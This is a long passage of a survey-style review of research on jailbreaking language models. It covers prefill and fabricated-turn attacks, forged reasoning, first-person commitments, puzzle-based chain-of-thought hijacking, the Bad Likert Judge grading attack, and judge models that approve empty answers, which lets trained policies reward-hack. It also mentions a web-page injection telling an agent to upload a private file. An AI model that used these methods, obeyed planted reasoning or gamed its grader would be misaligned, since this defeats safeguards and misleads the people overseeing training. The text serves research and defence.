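Bach and colleagues have one strong experimental result. While Llama 3.1 8B was generating an answer, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the gap between the two. This cut the success rate of four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%, which shows that the differences between the models affect safety. But the method works by amplifying those differences, so training must have left a usable safety signal after the supplied opening. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that training barely affected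 those positions.

Two papers from 2026 come closer to explaining the cause. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that once the first words of a refusal are in place, the base model already gives high probability to the rest, so training has little left to correct there. They prove that the gradients at later positions must be small if the base model predicts each later token with probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value the theorem's bound is too loose to rule anything out, so the proof supports the idea but doesn't show that it explains the behaviour of real models.

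In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) considers the harmfulness of the whole answer and proves that the training signal at a position depends on how much the choice of token there still affects the expected harm. The signal is zero once the earlier tokens have settled whether the answer is harmful. This predicts that the depth of alignment depends on where in an answer the harm is decided, which a general fading of the signal with position would not.

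Lyu and colleagues also found that factors other than depth matter. They inserted a 25-token harmful passage partway through a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat, after some extra training on ordinary refusals, went on to produce harmful text 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% when a passage of the same length came at the start of the answer. Starting with a refusal gave the model no measurable protection. The tendency to continue the most recent text seems to operate anywhere in an answer, and shallow alignment explains why training did so little to counter it.

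### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an older explanation. In training, a chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a message in which the first two objectives conflict with the third.

An instruction to begin with certain words looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. Refusals rarely follow such openings in its original training data, so once the model has written the opening, it is more likely to continue with an answer.

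Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. GPT-4 answered 22% of them (about seven) when the message demanded a willing opening, 6% (about two) when the demanded opening was only "Hello!", and 3% (about one) with no attack. The sample is small, but the "Hello!" control suggests that an instruction about how to begin had little effect by itself, so most of the increase must have come from the content of the opening.

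Claude v1.3 refused every request in all three conditions. The attack was more effective when combined with refusal suppression and a request encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The success rate was then 56% on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude.

This account fails to predict which objective a model will follow, so it is compatible with both GPT-4 giving seven answers and Claude giving none. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because they had no access to either model's internals. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls competing objectives a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for such failures are not understood well enough.

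The account fits well with shallow alignment. Wei and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, included a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training can make a model refuse while incurring little of this penalty by changing only a few opening words. They argue that making models larger will not remove the conflict, since it comes from the training objective.

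The two explanations cover different routes. Wei and colleagues did not let their attackers alter the conversation history, so the entries for prefills and fabricated turns in the last column apply their argument to cases they did not test.

| Route | Does it skip the likeliest point of refusal? | Do competing objectives apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Yes | In part: there is no instruction to obey, but there is pressure to continue plausibly |
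| Requested opening | Only once the model has written the opening | Yes |
| Fabricated turn | No, because the model begins a new reply | In part: the new message can look like an ordinary follow-up |
| Supplied procedure | No | Yes: following the steps conflicts with withholding the result |

### Response Attack

Fabricated turns need a separate explanation because the model still writes the first word of its new reply and can refuse there. The conditional-probability account broadly applies, since the invented history is part of x and so affects P(y₁ | x), but it does not predict which kinds of history have the most effect. *Response Attack*, by Miao and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on this.

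The attack has the two versions described earlier, one with a full fabricated answer and one with only an outline. In both, an auxiliary model without safety restrictions writes a version of the request that sounds legitimate (for example, as academic research or as part of a story), the answer to it, and a follow-up message. The target model receives the rewritten request and the answer as conversation history, and the follow-up as the user's latest message.

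Miao and colleagues tested the attack on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, against eight models from 2025 or earlier: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sizes of Llama 3, a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama, and QwQ-32B. With up to three invented dialogues per request, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 94.8% for full answers and 89.1% for outlines. The best of nine rival attacks reached 82.8%. Full answers and outlines did equally well on QwQ-32B, but full answers did 16.5 points better on the smaller Llama 3.

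They removed or changed one part at a time to see which parts mattered. These tests allowed only one dialogue per request, so the rates are lower. The table gives averages over the eight models for the version with a full answer.

| What the target model received | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 78.7% |
| The fabricated answer and follow-up, without the rewritten request | 75.6% |
| All three parts pasted into one message without role labels | 74.8% |
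| A dialogue built from the original request, with no rewriting | 57.2% |
| The rewritten request alone | 48.5% |
| A sentence of agreement in place of the fabricated answer | 40.5% |

Prefilling the current reply with a bare sentence of agreement made Vicuna comply about 85% of the time. The variant of this attack that put such a sentence in a fabricated earlier turn did worse than the rewritten request alone. A fabricated turn seems to need substance, such as text on the subject that the model can extend.

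The attack lost only about four points when the attacker pasted everything into one message with no role labels, so someone with only a text box can use it, and stripping counterfeit role markers will not stop it. The result also suggests that the attack does not depend on the model treating the supplied answer as its own, and that relevant text anywhere in the conversation can have much the same effect.

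Miao and colleagues conclude that the fabricated answer is the main reason the attack works, but their tests do not establish this. When they removed the answer, they also removed the follow-up message, so either removal could explain the drop from 78.7% to 48.5%. They also point out that priming without rewriting (57.2%) beats rewriting without priming (48.5%), but on GPT-4.1 rewriting alone does better (51.0% against 20.0%). With outlines, priming alone averages only 29.9%. The safer conclusion is that the parts of the attack reinforce one another and that their relative importance depends on the model.

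A high success rate also doesn't show how much the attacker gained. In the full-answer version, the attacker already has a harmful answer before contacting the target model. The judge model classifies the new reply as harmful or not, without checking whether it adds anything to the answer the attacker supplied. GPT-4o's replies shared few long phrases with the planted answers, which rules out wholesale copying, but they could still be paraphrases.

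Of the defences tested, a filter for unnatural text had no effect, because the dialogues read normally. Llama Guard 3 did best, cutting the success rate of the full-answer version of the attack on GPT-4o from 94.5% to 48.0%. OpenAI's moderation service cut it to 53.5%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Llama Guard checked the whole dialogue and the moderation service checked only the final message.

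The conclusion of the latest version also proposes defending models by fine-tuning them on primed dialogues that end in refusals. Miao and colleagues write that this works better than Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service and leaves the model as helpful as before. The paper gives no experiment, training details or figures for this claim. The idea is plausible because it resembles recovery training, except that the bad start is in an earlier turn instead of the current one. But developers should treat it as a proposal to test until someone publishes results.

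## How supplied reasoning or a supplied procedure steers a model

An attacker can also supply the thinking that leads up to the answer instead of the answer's opening. The library assistant that must not reveal the end of the lighthouse mystery can illustrate the three main ways to do this.

In a forged-reasoning attack, the visitor asks for the ending and adds a passage that imitates the model's reasoning. The visitor writes there that they have already finished the book, so the rule about endings does not apply. A model that mistakes the passage for its own reasoning will act on that conclusion. A programmer who can write in the reasoning stage can put the passage there directly.

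In a supplied framework, the visitor provides the steps and the model does the reasoning. Here the assistant has to list the main characters, say what each one wants, and say where each one is on the last page. The visitor doesn't explicitly ask for the ending in any of these steps, but the assistant can't complete the last one without revealing it.

The visitor gives the model the role of an evaluator, supplies a grading scale and asks for a sample answer at each grade. The scale might rate summaries of the lighthouse mystery from 1, which reveals nothing, to 3, which reveals everything, so the sample for grade 3 contains the ending. Unlike in the earlier quiz example, the model writes all the content itself.

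Supplied frameworks and evaluator's roles are forms of meta-prompting, while forged reasoning is closer to a fabricated turn.

### Why reasoning can help or hurt

A model that reasons before it answers can restate the request, identify a problem, recall the relevant rule and refuse, even if its reasoning began by favoring compliance. But the answer depends on the reasoning, so reasoning that ends in a decision to comply makes a harmful answer likely.

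*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) traces this dependence sentence by sentence. The researchers kept the first few sentences of a model's reasoning, had the model write the rest and the answer ten times, and scored the results. They then repeated the process, keeping one more sentence each time. For this test they picked requests where the outcome varied widely between lines of reasoning, but hardly at all between answers that followed the same reasoning. The reasoning determines whether the model refuses such requests, so an attacker who can write in the reasoning presumably has the most to gain on them. Because the researchers selected the requests for this property, the test doesn't show how common they are.

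Reasoning can also undo a refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate at each token how strongly the model was heading towards a refusal. In models that do badly on safety benchmarks, the score dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning. In better-aligned models, such as Phi and Qwen3-thinking, it dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose. Cutting the reasoning short by prefilling the marker that ends it reduced the drop and made the poorly aligned models safer, since they refused more often.

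### Forged reasoning in the model's own turn

*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, September 2026) separates the effect of forged reasoning from that of a supplied opening. The researchers sent each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, to three reasoning models under six conditions, for a total of 1,800 cases. The conditions used three kinds of opening (none, a fixed phrase expressing willingness, and a phrase that also named the requested content), each with and without forged reasoning.

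Only DeepSeek's interface has an editable field for the model's reasoning, so for Gemini and Claude the researchers put an imitation reasoning block at the start of the answer. Wizard-Vicuna-30B, an older model without safety training, wrote separate reasoning for each request. The researchers ended each piece of reasoning with the same sentence to discourage the target model from reasoning further.

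DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the three targets, was also the judge. It graded only the newly generated text, as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. A partial hit meant that the model wrote more than a sentence of harmful content before stopping. The table gives the share of hits.

| Forged reasoning | Supplied opening | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
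| No | None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| No | Fixed phrase | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| No | Names the content | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Yes | None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Fixed phrase | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Yes | Names the content | 97% | 76% | 0% |

Forged reasoning almost never worked by itself. Adding it to an opening raised the success rate by 14 to 21 percentage points on Gemini and by 20 to 46 on DeepSeek. DeepSeek showed the largest gain with the fixed phrase, the weakest opening that still had some effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack, although it gave partial hits on 8% of requests when forged reasoning preceded the fixed phrase.

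Brůna and colleagues attribute the null result to where the forged text stops. The reasoning ends with a complete sentence, so many continuations are plausible, including the refusals that safety training made likely. The supplied openings stop mid-sentence, so most plausible continuations comply with the request. Brůna and colleagues base this explanation on the finding that the same reasoning works when an unfinished opening follows it, but they did not measure token probabilities.

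Shallow alignment offers a slightly different explanation, since after forged reasoning alone the model still writes the first word of its answer. A further test could separate the two explanations by following the forged reasoning with an answer opening that is a complete sentence. The attack should mostly fail if it depends on the sentence being unfinished, and mostly work if it depends on the model starting partway through its answer.

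The same method succeeded on 99% of requests with one model and 1% with another, so susceptibility varies enormously, but three models are too few to show why. Brůna and colleagues had expected models with editable reasoning to resist a supplied opening better, because the model could reconsider in its reasoning, and they count DeepSeek's lower rates as partial support. But this compares only two models, which also differ in developer, training and filtering. In the partial hit they print as an example, the model changes course in the middle of the answer, which a model can also do without any reasoning stage.

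The reason for Claude's resistance is equally uncertain. Anthropic says it evaluates its models for susceptibility to prefills, and Brůna and colleagues suggest that recent Claude models may be better at detecting text they did not write, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

The zero success rates also have a margin of error. An attack with a true success rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of producing no hits in 100 tries, so the results don't rule out a rate that high, which would be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. One researcher regraded 100 replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 92, but all 100 came from DeepSeek in a single condition. All the requests come from one benchmark that has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models to refuse them.

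### Forged reasoning in a user's message

Other researchers have found that forged reasoning alone can work very well, so the null result does not hold in general. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, had an auxiliary model write a passage in the style of the target model's own reasoning, then put it in an ordinary user message after the harmful request. They tested this on six OpenAI models: two open-weight gpt-oss models, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5.

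On 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models. It also worked from a web page, in a test where an agent had to summarise a page containing a hidden command to upload a private file. The command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rates to between 56% and 70%.

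Two variations suggest that the models mistook the text for their own thinking instead of finding it persuasive. In one, the forged reasoning gave an absurd reason for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt, and worked about as well as when it gave a plausible one (60% against 63%). In the other, a model rephrased the forged reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the mannerisms of the target's reasoning, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

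Ye and colleagues also measured how models represent the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages in the markers for different roles and trained a linear probe to recover the role from the model's activations, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tried it on a short conversation about gardening, where the style of the text affected the probe's output far more than the markers did. The probe assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers labelled the whole conversation as user text.

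Forged reasoning averaged 79% on this measure and its rephrased version 29%, while the models' genuine reasoning averaged 68%. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time with the lowest-scoring texts and 90% of the time with the highest-scoring ones. Half of these attempts used the rephrased version, so the trend partly repeats the comparison between the two versions. A separate test on agents avoided this problem by keeping the hidden command fixed and varying only the text around it. Success rose from 2% to 70% as the command scored higher on the probe for resembling a user's message.

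These results also help explain why fabricated dialogues were almost as effective when the attacker pasted them into one message without role labels. If a model infers who wrote a text mostly from how it reads, removing the labels makes little difference.

Style may explain the conflict with Brůna and colleagues. Their forged reasoning came from an old model that would not be expected to write like Gemini, DeepSeek or Claude, and Ye and colleagues found that losing the target's style removes most of the effect. But the two studies also placed the text in different turns and tested different models, so style is only the most likely explanation. Putting style-matched reasoning in DeepSeek's reasoning field, with no opening after it, would test this directly. Until then, testers should try style-matched forged reasoning in both the model's turn and the user's message.

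### First-person commitments and supplied steps

An attacker may need to supply only a first-person sentence, not a whole line of reasoning. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) claim in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* that a first-person commitment makes a model treat a task as its own goal and delay checking whether the task is acceptable. In the library example, the message might say "I will explain how each character's story ends" instead of "A visitor has asked me to explain how each character's story ends". They call the result path drift, in which a series of reasoning steps that each look acceptable leads to a harmful answer.

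With the first-person wording, models wrote an average of 17 reasoning steps, compared with 9 for the third-person wording. The first safety concern appeared at step 9 instead of step 3, which is later even in proportion to the longer reasoning. On 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, all nine open-weight reasoning models tested refused less often with the first-person wording.

Under the first-person wording, refusal phrases fell from about 0.4–0.5% of one 14-billion-parameter model's output to about 0.01%, but words such as "legal" and "ethical" remained about as common as before. They became rarer only when the prompt also included an instruction to ignore ethics. The model apparently kept mentioning ethical concerns after it had stopped refusing, so a monitor that treats such words as a sign of safety would miss the change.

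Huang and colleagues built a full attack by combining the first-person wording with a long, cluttered prompt and a template of steps for the model to follow. They then measured how often two DeepSeek-R1 models refused when one component was missing.

| Version of the attack | Refusals, 14B model | Refusals, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| All three components | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Without the cluttered prompt | 21.5% | 29.2% |
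| Third-person wording instead of first-person | 37.5% | 15.8% |
| Without the template of steps | 42.7% | 16.7% |

Removing the template, which is a supplied framework, restored more refusals on the smaller model than any other change. Huang and colleagues say that each component reduces refusals independently, but these comparisons all start from the full attack, so they measure what a component adds to the other two, not how well it works alone. Even without the template, the 14B model refused fewer than half of the requests.

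Another experiment gives weaker support. Huang and colleagues made the prompt more suggestive in steps, and the score that models gave to the word "harm" rose with each addition. They interpret this as a gradual build-up towards unsafe output, but a prompt that hints more strongly at a subject will make words about that subject more likely in any answer, including a refusal.

They tested two defences on three open-weight models, again with 520 AdvBench requests. The first detects first-person commitments and starts the model's output with a short cue that attributes the request to the user. The second inserts a reminder, partway through the reasoning, that the model must refuse content that breaks its guidelines. Each defence raised the refusal rate, in some cases almost to the rate for the third-person wording, and the two together raised it above that rate.

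The operator writes both defences as prefills, so they work only where the operator can write in the model's turn and the attacker can't overwrite the prefill. Huang and colleagues leave false positives to later work, which is an important omission because a model that is repeatedly reminded to refuse may also refuse harmless requests more often.

### How long harmless reasoning weakens a refusal

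A supplied task can weaken a refusal even if its steps have little to do with the harmful request. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models a difficult but harmless puzzle, such as a sudoku or a logic grid, with the harmful request at the end. The model writes the reasoning itself, and the attacker controls only the subject of that reasoning and, to some extent, its length. Zhao and colleagues report that longer reasoning makes refusals less reliable, whereas earlier work had suggested the opposite.

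The researchers first ran a pilot study on s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The model complied with 27% of the requests when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason at length. Like the work on the refusal cliff, these results suggest that some models refuse more often when they reason less.

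For the full attack, a second model wrote the puzzle prompt and revised it after seeing whether the target refused and how long it reasoned. The attack succeeded on 99% of 100 HarmBench requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% with o4-mini, 100% with Grok 3 Mini and 94% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The best of three rival attacks on reasoning models reached 69%, 65%, 66% and 22% on the same models. The new attack also succeeded on every request with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking.

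These figures do not isolate the effect of length, because the second model also disguised the harmful goal by translating it into the abstract terms of the puzzle, and it could keep revising a prompt that failed. In a test on GPT-5-mini with 50 requests, the attack's success rate showed no sign of a trend with reasoning effort. It was 72% at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort, a difference of at most four requests. Zhao and colleagues note that the effort setting is not the same as the length of the reasoning.

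The better evidence about length comes from inside Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers. Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the activations raised the ASR on harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore has a strong causal influence on whether this model refuses. They measured its strength at the last token of the input as

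R = ⟨h, v⟩

where h is the activation at that token, v is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and the brackets denote the inner product. A larger R means a stronger refusal signal.

They then put the same puzzle in front of each request and cut the model's reasoning about it to six different lengths. As the reasoning grew longer, R fell for harmful requests, mostly in the later layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. This is a cleaner test than the attack itself because only the length of the reasoning changes. A similar pattern appeared in gpt-oss-20b.

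Zhao and colleagues call the effect "refusal dilution" and attribute it to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on every earlier one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights. For each head, they calculated

attention ratio = (attention to the harmful request) ÷ (attention to the puzzle)

counting only tokens in the prompt. The ratio fell as the reasoning grew longer, most clearly in layers 15 to 35. Since the prompt had not changed, the model must have been giving the harmful request a smaller share of its attention relative to the puzzle.

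The causal test used the 60 heads in those layers whose ratio fell most consistently with length. Disabling six of these heads weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads. Disabling selected heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than disabling those in later layers, which suggests that the loss of attention begins before the model has determined whether to refuse.

This shows that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal, but not that the attack works because they pay less attention to the request. A stronger test would restore the lost attention during long reasoning and check whether the model refuses again. The published test also measures the change in R, not in the answers. There is good evidence that dilution explains what happens to the signal in Qwen3-14B. It is also a plausible explanation for the success rates on Gemini, Grok and Claude, but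 this hasn't been tested.

### The evaluator's role

*Bad Likert Judge*, from the end of 2024, describes the best-known attack that uses a grading scale. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested it. A Likert scale measures how far someone agrees with a statement. The attacker first asks the target model to act as a judge that scores other models' replies for harmfulness, and explains the scale. Next, the attacker asks for examples of replies at different scores, and may then ask the model once or twice to expand the highest-scoring example.

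Unit 42's explanation is that a model able to grade harmful content must have learned what such content looks like, and that an indirect request for that knowledge may not trigger a refusal. The experiment did not test this explanation, which could be done by asking for the same examples without giving the model a judge's role. It compared the attack only with sending each request directly, so the extra turns could account for part of the difference.

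The test covered 1,440 cases on six anonymous models. The attack raised the success rate by more than 60% on average according to the report's summary, but by more than 75 percentage points according to its main text. The results for individual models fit the lower figure. Model 6 rose by about 28 points, from 59.4% to 87.6%, and Model 5 averaged only 32% under attack. To bring the average above 75 points, the other four models would have had to gain more than 95 points each, and none gained nearly that much.

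The attack was much worse at extracting an operator's secrets. It obtained the system prompt from Model 1 every time but never from the other five models, whose replies about it were usually too generic to reveal anything. A grading scale can get a model to produce text it is already able to write, but this result suggests it is less effective at extracting specific text that the model has instructions to protect.

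Unit 42 also repeated the attack with the strongest available content filters on both prompts and replies. It reports that the filters reduced the success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points. The average success rate without filters was lower than 89.2%, so the figure is probably a relative reduction.

Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* tested the attack on 17 consumer chatbots and similar services, with researchers typing the prompts by hand. It was published after the original report, but its data are from 10 November 2024, before that report came out. Giving the model the evaluator's role succeeded in 45.9% of attempts to obtain harmful content. Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, succeeded in 43.2%. Telling the model to write a story needed only one message and did better than either,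 with success rates between 52.1% and 73.9% depending on the subject.

In early 2025, Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reported that the attack also worked on DeepSeek's models and needed little or no expertise. No test on 2026 models appears to have been published, so the attack's current success rate is unknown.

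## When the target is a model that grades answers

In the evaluator's-role attack, the attacker asks an ordinary chat model to pretend to be a judge. In other attacks, the attacker targets a model that is actually used to grade answers and tries to get a good grade for an answer that doesn't deserve one.

### What judge models do

Some judge models choose the better of two answers, some score a single answer, and others check an answer against a known correct one, called a reference. A simple program can do the last of these when the answers are numbers, but it often fails when an answer can be written in several ways, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average across several sets of maths problems. A judge model can recognise more of these equivalent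 forms.

On a benchmark, the judge's verdicts add up to a score, so a wrong verdict misleads its readers. In reinforcement learning, each verdict is a reward. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to a question, and the judge approves or rejects each one. The training software then makes answers like the approved ones more likely, so a wrong verdict changes the policy.

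A judge reads everything as one text, so the probability that it approves an answer is

P(YES | instructions, question, reference, answer)

A judge model reads an answer written by whoever it is grading, and the words of that answer affect the verdict just as the grading instructions do. An attacker can address the judge directly in the answer, for example by claiming that someone has already verified it, or can submit text that only looks like the start of a good solution. Unlike in a prefill attack, the attacker never writes in the judge's own turn.

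### Approval for empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges approve answers that contain no solution. Of the ten answers tested, four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were stock openers: a heading that announces a thought process, a promise to work step by step, and the word "solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

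The judges compared each of these with the reference answers to 18,252 questions from five datasets. Three contain maths problems, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH to the AIME competition. The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover general subjects. The general-purpose judges were instructed to reply with only YES or NO, and to reply NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every YES was a false positive.

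| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (trained to grade) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to grade) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained to grade) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

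The averages cover all ten answers and all five datasets, and the worst case is the highest rate for one answer on one dataset. Qwen2.5-72B and LLaMA3-70B approved the thought-process heading alone on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset. The blank space produced the rate of up to 35% that Zhao and colleagues report for GPT-4o on punctuation. With a colon, GPT-4o's rate never exceeded 24.4%.

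A judge that rejects nearly all empty answers on one benchmark can approve many on another. Claude 4 Sonnet approved 0.7% of them on Multi-subject RLVR and 28.2% on AIME, whereas GPT-4o approved 10.4% on Multi-subject RLVR and 3.6% on AIME. Larger judges are not always more resistant. In the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy and resistance, while those with 32 and 72 billion approved empty answers more often. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, approved the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on real answers agreed with GPT-4o's only slightly more often than chance.

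### Why judges approve them

An opener might work partly by priming the judge, since it reads like the first line of a solution. But a blank space also works, and it has no words that could prime the judge.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. As a partial test, they removed the question from the judge's prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average error fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH.

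This may also explain the conflict with Huang and colleagues, who found that the same model approved single symbols only 0.4% of the time. Their general-purpose judges apparently did not see the question.

The explanation does not fit all the results. On NaturalReasoning, removing the question reduced Qwen2.5-72B's error only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so most of the errors there must have another cause. If judges were solving the questions themselves, they should also approve fewer empty answers when the questions are hard, because their own solutions would often be wrong. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B do, but LLaMA3-8B approved 82% of the empty answers on AIME, whose problems are far too hard for a model of its size to solve that often.

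Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably reduce errors. The average error fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### The training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The 7B model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its predictions moved sharply away from those of the original model. When they tested the trained model on 5,000 new questions, it replied to 94% of them with only the thought-process heading, and to most of the rest with some promise to work step by step. The judge rated about 90% of these replies correct.

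Huang and colleagues independently saw a similar collapse with a small judge they had fine-tuned. After about 450 training steps, rewards rose sharply while the policy's accuracy, as graded by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had begun to answer with single symbols or long strings of gibberish. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool with some kinds of empty answer. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against.

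A different judge, xVerify, went through the same kind of training without a collapse. It gives a verdict without writing reasoning, and Huang and colleagues think this helps because there is then no reasoning for an answer to steer. But the general-purpose judges in the *One Token* tests also gave only a verdict, and some approved most of the empty answers. The most resistant judges in the two studies combined verdict-only output with training on labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

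### What 600 false rewards do

A judge with a 60% false positive rate on empty answers would approve 600 of every 1,000 empty answers it grades.

On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model that submits only empty answers scores 60% instead of 0%. The error can also rank a model above one that solved more questions. For example, Model A solves 400 questions and leaves the other 600 empty, and it scores 76% because the grader approves 360 of the empty answers. Model B solves 500 and attempts the rest but gets them wrong, so it scores 50%.

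In training, the damage depends on how many questions the policy can solve. If the grader accepts 60% of empty answers, 1,000 of them earn 600 rewards. A policy that can solve 20% of the questions earns only 200 rewards from 1,000 real attempts, so training will favor empty answers. If the policy can solve 80%, real attempts earn 800 rewards and remain the better option.

Experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) support this prediction. Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained a small model on maths problems, using seven different judges to supply the rewards. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw in the judge. This happened only on hard problems, of which the model could initially solve about 17%, and never on easy ones, of which it could initially solve 76%.

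Their training method also makes each false reward count for more on hard problems, because it compares an answer with the others in a group of eight. If the judge approves a share q of the group, each approved answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

When the empty answer is the only one approved, q is 1/8 and the weight is about 2.5. When the judge also approves five real solutions, q is 6/8 and the weight is about 0.5. In the actual runs, an approved empty answer counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

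A policy can learn from an empty answer only if it sometimes produces one. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate each flaw's "exposure", which is the number of answers per training step multiplied by the share that have the flaw and by the judge's false positive rate for it. With 256 answers per step, 1% of them empty, and a 60% false positive rate, the exposure is about 1.5 false rewards per step. The first flaw the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six.

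The original model produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760, so the researchers had to plant them in its earlier training data. The results explain which flaw a policy finds first, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

Errors that a policy can't learn to trigger do less harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, express the strength of the training signal under random errors as

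J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

where the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. If a judge approves 60% of all wrong answers at random and rejects 10% of correct ones, J is 0.3. Correct answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, so the policy learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

In one cited experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without reward errors. In another, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing a particular word. Most of this evidence comes from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used Qwen.

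### The repaired judge

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on examples that included answers with a good opening and nothing else. They picked 20,000 questions at random from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each, and they kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task. They labelled all these sentences NO and added them to the original set, after checking that none matched the ten test answers. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data.

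The 7-billion-parameter judge approved 0.1% of the empty answers on average, and 2.9% in the worst case. The 32-billion-parameter version approved 0.8% and 5.4%.

The added sentences account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 examples without the additions, already averaged 1.1%, down from 12.6% for the untuned model. The additions helped most in the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

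Training a judge on so many extra rejections could make it reject good answers too, so the researchers compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o on 2,500 ordinary answers and with human verdicts on 500 of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They also ran the judge on two public tests of grading accuracy.

| Check | Repaired 7B judge | Multi-sub RM |
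|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4o (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| VerifyBench accuracy | 94.5% | 95.0% |
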